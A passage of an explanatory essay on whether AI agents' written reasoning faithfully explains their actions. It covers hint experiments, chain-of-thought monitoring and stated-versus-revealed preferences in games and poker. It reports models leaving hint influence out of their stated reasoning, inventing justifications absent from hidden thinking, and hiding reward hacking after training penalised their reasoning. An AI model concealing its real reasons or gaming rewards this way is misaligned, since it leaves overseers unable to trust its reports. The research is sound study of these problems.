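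Careful prompting sometimes worked as well as steering with features, or better. Worked examples couldn't make risk-taking change gradually in the lottery, but they could do this for the lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game, where an agent accepts or rejects a share of 100 tokens. There, worked examples with reasoning moved that minimum gradually between about 10 and 40 tokens. On the brick task, prompting the model to reason first raised its creativity score by 1.52 points, while steering lowered it by 0.23.

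Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer in the ultimatum game as altruism. Accepting helps the other player, since both players get nothing if the agent refuses. But a completely selfish agent would also accept, because a few tokens are better than none. If steering makes an agent accept 10 tokens out of 100, increased generosity and a desire for the tokens are both plausible explanations.

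## The inner monologue written before an action

Steering requires access to a model's internal activity, which most people who run simulations don't have. But they can always edit the text a model writes, and researchers have tested written reasoning this way since 2023. Nearly all of these experiments use exam questions, arithmetic or programming, so applying their results to simulated towns is an inference.

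Suppose it is a quarter to one, and the plan for John Lin, the pharmacist, has him eating lunch at the café at one o'clock. His prompt also describes him as "very hungry". The model writes a monologue, "I'm starving, and the café is just round the corner", and then the action, "go to the café".

Because the model reads its own words, "I'm starving" can make the café more likely, but the plan and the phrase "very hungry" can also affect the action directly. The overall chance of an action is a sum over all the monologues the model might have written:

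P(action | prompt) = Σ_m P(m | prompt) · P(action | prompt, m)

Here m is a monologue, P(m | prompt) is the chance that the model writes it, and P(action | prompt, m) is the chance that the action follows. The monologue matters only if the second probability differs from one monologue to another. If John goes to the café in 95% of runs after a monologue about hunger and in 93% after one about the weather, his thoughts have almost no effect on where he goes, even if he thinks about hunger every day. If the figures were 95% and 30%, his thoughts would have a large effect.

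A monologue can also affect the action and still leave out the main cause. The planned lunch might have led the model to write about hunger, and that text might then have led the agent to go to the café. Researchers therefore edit the reasoning to test whether it affects the action, and edit the prompt to test whether the reasoning omits a cause.

### Editing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model reason and answer, changed the reasoning, and had the model answer again. They made several kinds of change:

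- **Cutting it short.** The model has to answer after reading only part of its reasoning. If it gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, it didn't need the other four.
- **Inserting a mistake.** The researchers replace a step with a wrong one and let the model carry on from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.
- **Paraphrasing.** They reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. If the answer changes, something in the exact wording mattered.

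They included paraphrasing because a model could in principle store information in its choice of words, in a code that people can't read. Rewording the first half of the reasoning would destroy such a code, so the model would reach its original answer less often. But on most tasks, the model reached that answer more often as they paraphrased more of the reasoning. They concluded that any hidden code contributed little to the model's accuracy.

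Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that signs of unfaithful reasoning were strongest in larger models, which makes sense if larger models can more often get the answer without writing anything down. It also cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into the reasoning and examines what the model writes next, also links the reasoning's influence to the difficulty of the task.

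John's monologue about lunch is therefore less likely to affect what he does than a long passage in which he works out whether he can afford to close the pharmacy for a week.

How much a model's reasoning affects its answer also depends on the form the reasoning takes. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had models break a question into smaller ones and answer those first. When the researchers corrupted this reasoning, the final answer changed much more often than with an ordinary chain of thought. D2A also breaks a choice into parts, so its forecasts may influence the choice more than a free-form monologue would, though its ablations didn't test this.

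These tests are hard to interpret because the action can stay the same even if the monologue normally influences it. If researchers change John's monologue to "I've just eaten", the new text contradicts the prompt, and the model may treat it as a mistake and send John to the café as usual. The action may also stay the same because John had two reasons for it, either of which would have been enough.

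### Planting a hint

The other kind of test adds something to the prompt instead of altering the reasoning. If the addition changes the answer, researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Young recounts how Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 by adding misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the chain of thought.

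In 2025, researchers at Anthropic repeated the test with reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young notes that the unfaithful reasoning in this study tended to be longer than the faithful, so a long monologue may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

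Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered them again with each of six hints. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. He counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model switched to that answer.

Five of the hints were sentences or tags added to the prompt, and together they changed 10,276 answers. Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", and a panel of three language models judged only the cases where the program found none.

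| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
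| Somebody took this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

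By the same judgement, the two social hints (an expert's opinion and the model's own earlier answer) had the lowest rates. Young suggests that admitting to such influence may conflict with the models' training to reason independently, while developers may have trained them to point out things like a stolen answer key.

Chance may explain part of the low rate for the earlier conversation. Young's sixth hint only reordered the options to put the wrong answer first, without suggesting anything in words, yet 186 of about 6,000 answers changed to the target. If answers change about that often by chance, chance could account for more than a quarter of the 650 changes attributed to the earlier conversation. In those cases, leaving the hint out of the reasoning would have been accurate. Young ran each combination once, so his data can't show which changes the hint caused.

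The social hints are the most relevant to simulated towns, because a character's prompt is full of its own earlier plans and its neighbours' opinions. Young also cites an experiment by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. John's planned lunch is a helpful hint. Nothing about it is wrong or suspicious, and "I'm starving" reads better as an inner monologue, so the model is unlikely to mention the plan.

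### What counts as acknowledging a hint

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, shows how much the rates depend on the counting method. The phrase search alone gave 74.4% for the same 10,276 cases, which is between the two figures in the last row of the table.

The methods disagreed most about the professor. In 883 cases, the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgement but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened in only 2 cases. A phrase match counted even if the model mentioned the professor in passing and then argued for the answer as if it had worked it out alone.

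The method also changed which models scored highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first with 98.9% when Young used the phrase search and panel, but seventh with 68.3% when he used Claude Sonnet 4. This seems to conflict with his claim in *Lie to Me* that the models' ranking is stable across the two methods.

The same problem would come up with John. Suppose the model writes, "Lunch isn't until one, but I'm starving, so I'll go now." A search for the word "lunch" would find the plan, but the monologue presents it as something John is overriding, when it may be what sent him to the café. If it was, a faithful explanation would have to present the plan as a cause, so a judge that looks for dependence is a more suitable test than a word search. Its answers may still be wrong, since Young didn't check either method against human readers.

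### Hidden thinking and the monologue a reader sees

Reasoning models first produce what developers call thinking, which users often can't see, and then the visible answer. In a town that runs on such a model, the harness might ask for a "thought" and an "action", and both would be part of the visible answer. John's monologue would still come before his action in the log, but the model might already have chosen the café in its hidden thinking, which would make the monologue an after-the-fact explanation.

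In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer and searched the thinking and the answer text separately for keywords about the hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |

The models differed widely. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer in 94.7% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned a hint in 93% of its thinking traces but in none of its 819 answers.

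These numbers probably overstate how much the models concealed. Young read more than 60 of the cases, and in the models with the largest gaps, the answer was usually just a letter. The prompt had told the models to select exactly one answer, so a bare letter was a reasonable response, and it contains no explanation that could be unfaithful. Some of the keywords, such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", also appear in ordinary reasoning. The thinking was usually thousands of tokens long, so it was much more likely than the answer to contain one by chance.

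The cases in which a model did explain its answer are more worrying. One question concerned the effects of diabetes on patients with a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-R1's thinking included a medical argument for option B, but the hint pointed to D. In its answer, the model chose D and argued that diabetes dilutes the urine, leaving fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. This argument appears nowhere in its thinking. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its thinking that it would avoid stating that "D is false" in its final reasoning "to avoid confusion".

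A simulated character could do the same thing for harmless reasons. The hidden thinking might read, "The plan has lunch at one and it's 12:45, so he should go to the café. Write something in character." The monologue would then be "I'm starving". Researchers could catch the mismatch if the harness saved the hidden thinking and the company behind the model made it available.

The hidden thinking also seems to be an incomplete record, since 11.8% of cases had no keywords in either the thinking or the answer. Young stresses that the thinking is a second piece of generated text and doesn't directly show how the model computed its answer. For example, when Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation, its writing showed no clear sign of the emotion.

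### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers can also make written reasoning less faithful by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

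Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

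If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. The model still mentioned most of them.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though both come from a small run that wasn't part of any released model.

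A game studio could make the same mistake. Suppose it trains a model to play townspeople and penalizes monologues that break the illusion, such as "My plan has lunch at one, so I'd better go." The model might learn to write "I'm starving" while still following the plan. Its monologues would be more believable but less faithful to how it decides. Most of the simulations described so far prompt a model without training it further, but the model's developer has already trained it.

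Reasoning can also stop reflecting what drives a model's answers even when training doesn't penalise the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems that came with a hint, which was correct 75% of the time, so the model could get most of them right without doing any arithmetic. With ordinary training, which rewarded only results, the model increasingly followed the hint even when the hint was wrong, but its reasoning seldom mentioned the hint. Four changes to the training all made the model mention the hint much more often.

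Developers can also reward informative reasoning directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. They measure this with mutual information, which has the standard definition

I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C)

where C is the reasoning, A is the output, H(A) is how uncertain the output is beforehand, and H(A | C) is how uncertain it is to someone who has read the reasoning. If John is equally likely to go to the café or the library, H(A) is 1 bit. If his monologue always reveals which, H(A | C) is 0 and the monologue carries the full bit.

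They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor. It made all three easier to monitor. In models without this problem, it also made unsafe responses easier to predict.

This reward is better suited to predicting actions than to explaining them. "I think I'll go to the café" contains the full bit of information about John's next action but no reason for it. A model could earn the reward by producing monologues that state its choices clearly but leave out the plan.

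### Both tests on John's monologue

In hint experiments on exam questions, each question has a correct answer, so a switch to the hinted wrong one is easy to notice. A simulated town has no correct place to have lunch, and the model's output varies from run to run, so researchers would have to compare how often John goes to the café across many runs of the same moment.

Here are invented results for 100 runs of each version.

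| What the researchers change | Trips to the café | Monologues that mention hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 90 |
| Monologue replaced with "..." | 92 | – |
| Monologue replaced with "I'm not hungry at all" | 87 | – |
| "Very hungry" removed from the prompt | 91 | 55 |
| Lunch removed from the plan | 41 | 92 |

In the second and third rows, the model receives the researchers' text in place of its own monologue and writes only the action. In the last two rows, it writes a new monologue from the changed prompt.

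Replacing the monologue hardly changes where John goes, so on these numbers it has little influence on his decision. Removing the words "very hungry" makes him mention hunger less often but barely reduces the trips. He still mentions it in 55 runs, presumably because it is lunchtime. Removing lunch from the plan cuts the trips by more than half, but he mentions hunger as often as before. If his original monologues seldom mention the plan, "I'm starving" is a plausible explanation that omits the main cause of the trips.

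The same monologue could be faithful at 4 pm, when John has no meal planned. Suppose he then goes to the café in 60 of 100 runs, but in only 15 when the researchers remove "very hungry" from the prompt. Hunger would be the main cause of the trip, so "I'm starving" would be an accurate explanation.

It might still be unclear whether hunger affected John's decisions through the monologue. To find out, the researchers could keep the monologue "I'm starving" and remove the description of hunger from the prompt, then keep the description and remove the monologue. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* similarly compares how sensitive arithmetic answers are to the hint in the prompt and to the hint in the reasoning. If John's trips depended on the monologue, his thoughts would be influencing his decisions. If the trips depended only on the prompt, the monologue would play no part in the decision, but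 it would still be faithful, since an explanation only has to name the right cause.

### Incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Some researchers think that hint experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* re-examines cases where the reasoning is usually judged unfaithful because the model followed a hint without mentioning it. The paper replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the model was using the reasoning, and the paper counts it as faithful by this measure.

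This is a fair reply to the claim that reasoning must have no effect on the answer if it leaves out the hint. But the hint experiment tests whether the reasoning reveals the hint's influence. A model could follow a professor's suggestion by building an argument for the suggested answer and then relying on that argument. Replacing the argument with dots would then change the model's answer, but someone reading the argument would not know that the professor had influenced it.

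A stronger reply is that incomplete reasoning can still be worth reading. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers report that GPT-4o was much better at detecting reward hacking by a more advanced model during training when it could read that model's chain of thought than when it had only the actions and outputs. The chain of thought often contained explicit statements of the model's intention to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers monitor reasoning alongside other safety methods, even though some misbehaviour will go undetected.

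How much the gaps matter depends on what the reader wants to know. Monologues that leave out half the causes could still be very useful for guessing where John is heading, or for spotting characters in a simulated town who plan to steal from the shop. But they could mislead a researcher who wants to know what would happen if the pharmacy moved its lunch break to two o'clock. Going by the monologue, John is starving and would slip out at a quarter to one anyway. On the invented numbers above, he would more often stay at work, because he had been going to the café mainly because of the plan.

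Korbak and colleagues also warn that this way of monitoring models may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons to take the warning seriously. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. In a simulated town, more choices would then be like John's lunch, which the model can decide without writing a monologue first.

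## Whether agents do what they say

Suppose John Lin writes "I'm starving, so I'll go to the café" and then walks to the library. We can see without editing his monologue that his words and actions don't match. Comparing what agents say with what they do takes less work than editing their reasoning or planting hints in their prompts, but it is less conclusive.

An agent's words and actions can fail to match in three ways. Its behaviour may not match its general beliefs, as when John believes that pharmacists should stay at the counter all day but leaves it every noon. Its stated decision may not match its reasoning, as when he writes that he is starving and then decides to go to the library. Its action may not match its stated decision, as when he decides to go to the café but goes to the library. Nearly all the evidence comes from economic games, survey-style questions and poker, where mismatches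 are easier to count than in a simulated town.

### Beliefs about trust

In the Trust Game, a two-player experiment, the first player has $10 and chooses how much to send to the second. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player chooses how much to return. If the first player sends $6, the second receives $18 and might return $9, which leaves the first with $13. The amount sent is a common measure of trust.

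Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, used the game to test whether a language model's beliefs about people predict what it does when it plays them. They took 50 characters from an existing collection, each with an age, an education, political views and so on, and gave them random personality traits. Then they elicited each model's beliefs about how a trait such as age affects behaviour, in three ways:

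- The model ranked the age groups by how much they trust other people, without hearing about the game.
- It answered the same question after reading the rules of the game.
- It estimated how many dollars each age group would send.

The researchers had the model play each character as the first player. The prompt contained the rules and the character's profile, and the model had to write the character's belief, desire and intention before naming an amount. The other player moved afterwards, so nothing they did could affect the amount.

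The researchers then compared the model's predicted order of the groups with their actual order by average amount sent. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the median correlation over nine traits.

| How the researchers elicited the belief | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
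|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by trust, game not mentioned | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Ranking by trust, after the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate in dollars | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game first didn't improve the match, and it made the match worse for two of the models. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that dollar estimates give the most accurate rankings, but that isn't true of the smallest model.

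They also compared how much each trait mattered, using

η² = variation between the groups / total variation in the amounts sent

If η² for age is 0.1, age accounts for 10% of the variation. The dollar estimates greatly exaggerated some effects. For openness to experience, a personality trait, the predicted share of the variation was about 55 percentage points too high in all three models. A character that attributed a generous transfer to its open personality would be repeating the model's prediction about such people, but openness influenced the transfers much less than predicted.

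The individual correlations are rough. A trait with two values, such as whether the character is a US citizen, can score only 1 or −1, so guessing would give a perfect score half the time.

Next, the researchers put beliefs into the prompt of the model playing the game. Some prompts contained the model's own ranking, and others a ranking that the researchers had altered slightly or heavily. The table shows how closely the model's behaviour followed each belief.

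| Belief in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with the model's own belief) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | Below 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Reminding the Llama models of their own beliefs made them act on those beliefs more consistently, but it made Gemma less consistent. None of the models followed the altered beliefs well. So a researcher who writes "older people are more generous" into every prompt can't assume that the pensioners in a simulated town will give more. A pensioner might also cite that sentence as its reason for a gift it would have made anyway.

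For individual characters, Mannekote and colleagues had the model forecast how much a character would send in each of up to six rounds, against a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5. They measured the average error:

error = (1/R) · Σ |forecast − amount sent|

where R is the number of rounds. If the model forecasts $5, $5 and $6 and the character sends $5, $3 and $2, the errors are 0, 2 and 4, and the average is $2. Forecasts mostly got worse the further ahead they looked. A character's plan for the day in Smallville is also a forecast, but the harness puts it into later prompts, where it can help to make itself come true.

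### Opinions in a survey and in conversation

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, ran an experiment closer to life in a simulated town. Each agent first answered a short survey alone about its opinion on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and its openness to persuasion. The agents then discussed the topic in pairs, and another language model rated their agreement from 1 to 5.

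The agents behaved broadly as their surveys suggested, but not in detail. With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same opinion to 1.90 for pairs with opposite opinions. But two agents who both strongly liked something scored 4.8, while two who both strongly disliked it scored only 2.6. Among pairs with opposite opinions, the agents who had described themselves as least open to persuasion agreed the most. Mooney and colleagues ran four such detailed tests on nine small open models, and at most one model passed each test.

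The tests compared the agents with what theories of human discussion predict, and real people might fail some of them too. The rating model may also have mistaken shared complaints for disagreement. Still, when a stubborn agent gives way to its neighbour, it is hard to use its survey answers to explain what it did.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for differences between the two in language models. They asked GPT-4.1 whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and it answered yes. Then they had it choose a partner as Peter, an attractive man who earned $80,000. The options were Veronica, who looked average and earned $90,000, and Flora, who was very attractive and earned $70,000. It chose Flora.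 When they replaced Peter with Kate, and the women with two men who matched them in looks and income, it chose the richer man.

The two choices don't necessarily contradict the general answer, since Kate could be an exception to what most people do. The model's explanation is more worrying. When the researchers had it justify Kate's choice, it wrote about compatibility and long-term stability but not gender, though only the names and genders had changed. Matton and colleagues found the same kind of omission in the choice of a nurse.

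Gu and colleagues found that moving from a general question to a concrete scenario changed how often GPT-4.1 followed a principle by an average of 37 percentage points across 23 questions. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average change was 36 points. They left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that such choices are hypothetical because they have no consequences for the model. In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the task they picked. The models were more likely to pick the shorter of two versions when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the published scores, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar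 one only about 14% of the time.

These models weren't playing characters, but a model that was playing one could show the same tendency. A simulated shopkeeper might avoid a neighbour who wants his opinion of her hopeless business plan, then say he had shelves to stack. A reader who looked only at his profile and needs would find nothing to contradict that explanation.

A preference can also predict an agent's choices in one setting and have no effect in another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving members of one animal species or another. A ranking fitted to these choices predicted 94% of further choices. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Texts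 written for an outcome the model preferred won 51.2% of comparisons against texts written for one it ranked low, no better than chance. Texts written with a plain instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could see the difference.

This result is a reason to doubt a simulated baker who says she is taking extra care over the bread because she loves the harvest festival. She may well choose the festival over a concert every time, but loving it won't necessarily make her bake better bread.

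### Reporting one's own priorities

A model may also misreport how it weighs one consideration against another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this with medical decisions. For each patient, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate requests, it estimated the probability p that the patient was ill and reported how costly it considered each kind of mistake. If its decisions follow its reports, it should choose the option with the lowest expected cost:

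- diagnosing: (1 − p) · cost of a false alarm
- ruling out: p · cost of a missed illness
- deferring: cost of deferring

Suppose the probability of illness, p, is 0.2 and the model reports that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.8 from diagnosing the illness and 2 from ruling it out. If the model still rules it out, it is acting as if a missed illness were less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

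Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs that best explained each model's decisions, then checked how many decisions matched the fitted costs and how many matched the reported costs.

| Model | Decisions that match its reported costs | Decisions that match the fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

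The fitted costs have an advantage because they come from the decisions themselves, but the reported costs did badly even without that comparison. Those reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched less than a third of the decisions, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random.

Agents in a simulated town make similar trade-offs, for example between eating when hungry and finishing a shift. An agent that says "my work matters more to me than lunch" could name both considerations correctly but misreport their order of priority.

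### How the question changes the gap

Part of the gap between stated and revealed preferences comes from how researchers ask about them. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with how they chose in concrete dilemmas. When a model has to pick one of two values, it answers even if it has no real preference, which adds noise to the ranking.

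Allowing the models to answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions removed much of the noise. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between its stated ranking and its choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the researchers allowed the same answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because the models avoided choosing in most dilemmas and left few choices to build a ranking from. So the same model can look fairly consistent or completely inconsistent, depending on which answers it is allowed to give.

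Putting a model's stated ranking into the prompt didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and it made the Claude models' choices match less well. The Trust Game gave similarly mixed results.

Forced choices and looking too far ahead don't explain every mismatch. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the last round of several games, when there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model would earn for itself.

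### Knowing what the other player will do

Stated beliefs about a particular situation may also be wrong. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated games against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. They asked the models for these probabilities and used linear probes to estimate them from the models' internal activity. The probes' estimates were more accurate than the models' statements.

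The models also made poor use of their beliefs about the opponent. In about 95% of games, they would have earned more by choosing the best response to the probabilities that the probes found. They also earned less than the best response to their stated beliefs would have. When the researchers steered the models' activity towards a different belief about the opponent, their choices moved in the expected direction in only around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

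In this experiment the models had to answer with only the letter of their action, so they couldn't work out the best response in writing first. Most simulated agents do write something before they act, which raises the question of whether their decisions follow from what they wrote.

### Poker, where the reasoning has a right answer

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reported a "knowing-doing gap", in which models reason one way about a poker hand and play it another way. It used a language model to score the reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) split this into a gap between the agent's reasoning and its decision, and a gap between its decision and its action.

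In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five others with the table. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the hand, call by matching the bet, or raise it. Equity is the player's chance of winning the pot, with ties counting in part. Pot odds are the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If the pot contains 50 chips and it costs 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. If there were no further betting, a player with an equity of 0.167 would break even on average by calling, and a player with a higher equity would make money.

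Wang had agents write four labelled lines before acting: their equity, the pot odds, a rule and their decision. The prompt supplied the rule, which was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. Under the rule, it should have raised, because 0.42 is above the threshold of 0.217 (0.167 + 0.05). It copied out the rule correctly but wrote that its decision was to call.

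It explained that raising wasn't justified because of the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents". In the example as Wang prints it, this explanation comes after the decision. The stated numbers and rule don't explain the call, and readers can check this by subtraction without knowing how the model works.

Wang also calculated a reference action for every decision by simulating the rest of the hand 500 times and applying nearly the same rule. Haiku's action differed from the reference in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and all four lines were readable in 653 of these. In 37.8% of the 653, Haiku's estimate of equity was too far off. Another 28.8% were close calls. The remaining 33.4% were like the example: the numbers were reasonable and the rule was right, but the decision didn't follow from them.

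Of these 218 misapplications of the rule, 99.5% were risk-averse, meaning that the rule called for a raise and the agent did something more cautious. Wang argues that an agent that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions. This is reasonable, but the rule makes cautious mistakes easier to commit. When there is no bet to match, the pot odds are zero and the rule calls for a raise with any equity above 0.05, so almost any mistake is a cautious one. It is hard to judge how lopsided 99.5% is without knowing how often the rule called for a fold.

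An added instruction gives better evidence that caution plays a part. Wang told some agents to apply the rule mechanically, without remarks about the quality of the hand, and to raise even if the hand looked weak. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so Haiku could follow the rule more often than it did without the instruction. But the instruction both banned the cautious remarks and told agents to raise, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remarks themselves had any influence.

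The agent may have had a sensible reason to ignore the rule. Good players don't raise every time their equity is slightly better than the pot odds, and the model has probably learned this from writing about poker. If so, it used its general knowledge to decide while reciting a rule the prompt imposed. The decision might have been good poker, but the rule would still be an unfaithful explanation of it.

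DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, misapplied the rule in 3.1% of its decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the same kind of run. Its mistakes came mostly from poor estimates of equity. Whether an agent's reasoning explains its decisions can therefore depend on the model, even if the prompt is the same.

### When the parser makes the mistake

The step from decision to act was much more reliable. The act contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These low rates are unsurprising, because the model writes the action almost immediately after the decision and mostly has to repeat a word.

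Wang also tried a parser, a program that guessed each agent's stated decision from ordinary sentences by finding the last phrase such as "should raise." With this parser, the apparent rate of contradiction was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. If an agent wrote, "I'll call, though with one more heart I should raise," and then called, the parser would wrongly count a contradiction because it would treat "should raise" as the decision.

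The parser found a decision in only 51% of Haiku's answers and 76% of Gemini's. It found almost none in DeepSeek's, because that model returns its reasoning separately from its answer. The labelled decision appeared in only 62% of DeepSeek's answers, and the answers without one could have been less consistent.

Gemini provides the fairest comparison of the two methods. Judging by the published margins of error, both of its rates come from the same set of about 440 decisions, while Haiku's rate of 0.7% comes from a later, larger run with a different prompt. Even if Gemini's two rates came from different decisions, the drop from 22.0% to 1.8% is large enough to show that most of the apparent mismatches between what agents said and what they did were parsing errors.

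Replacing the parser with a language model doesn't remove the problem, as shown by the disagreements between Young's methods for judging reasoning. What talkative characters say in a simulated town would be harder to interpret than what players say at a poker table, because people often mention things they have decided not to do.

### Consistent and still wrong

An agent could pass all these checks and still give false reasons. When John writes that he is starving and goes to the café, his words and actions match even if he went mainly because of his schedule.

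In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes that happen to agree. They argue that even tests that change a model's prompt and check its answer measure only consistency, because they don't measure what happens inside the model.

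*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that such tests do reveal something about the real process. If changing one part of the prompt changes the probabilities of the answers, then the answer depends on that part, whatever happens inside the model. This seems right, and it is why we can learn more by deleting lunch from John's schedule than by reading his thoughts. But the argument doesn't support simply comparing an agent's words with its actions, because that involves no change to the prompt.

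Inconsistency is easier to interpret. If Haiku calls when its numbers and rule imply a raise, they can't fully explain the call. These comparisons can therefore rule out some reasons but not confirm the others.

### Daily life has no reference action

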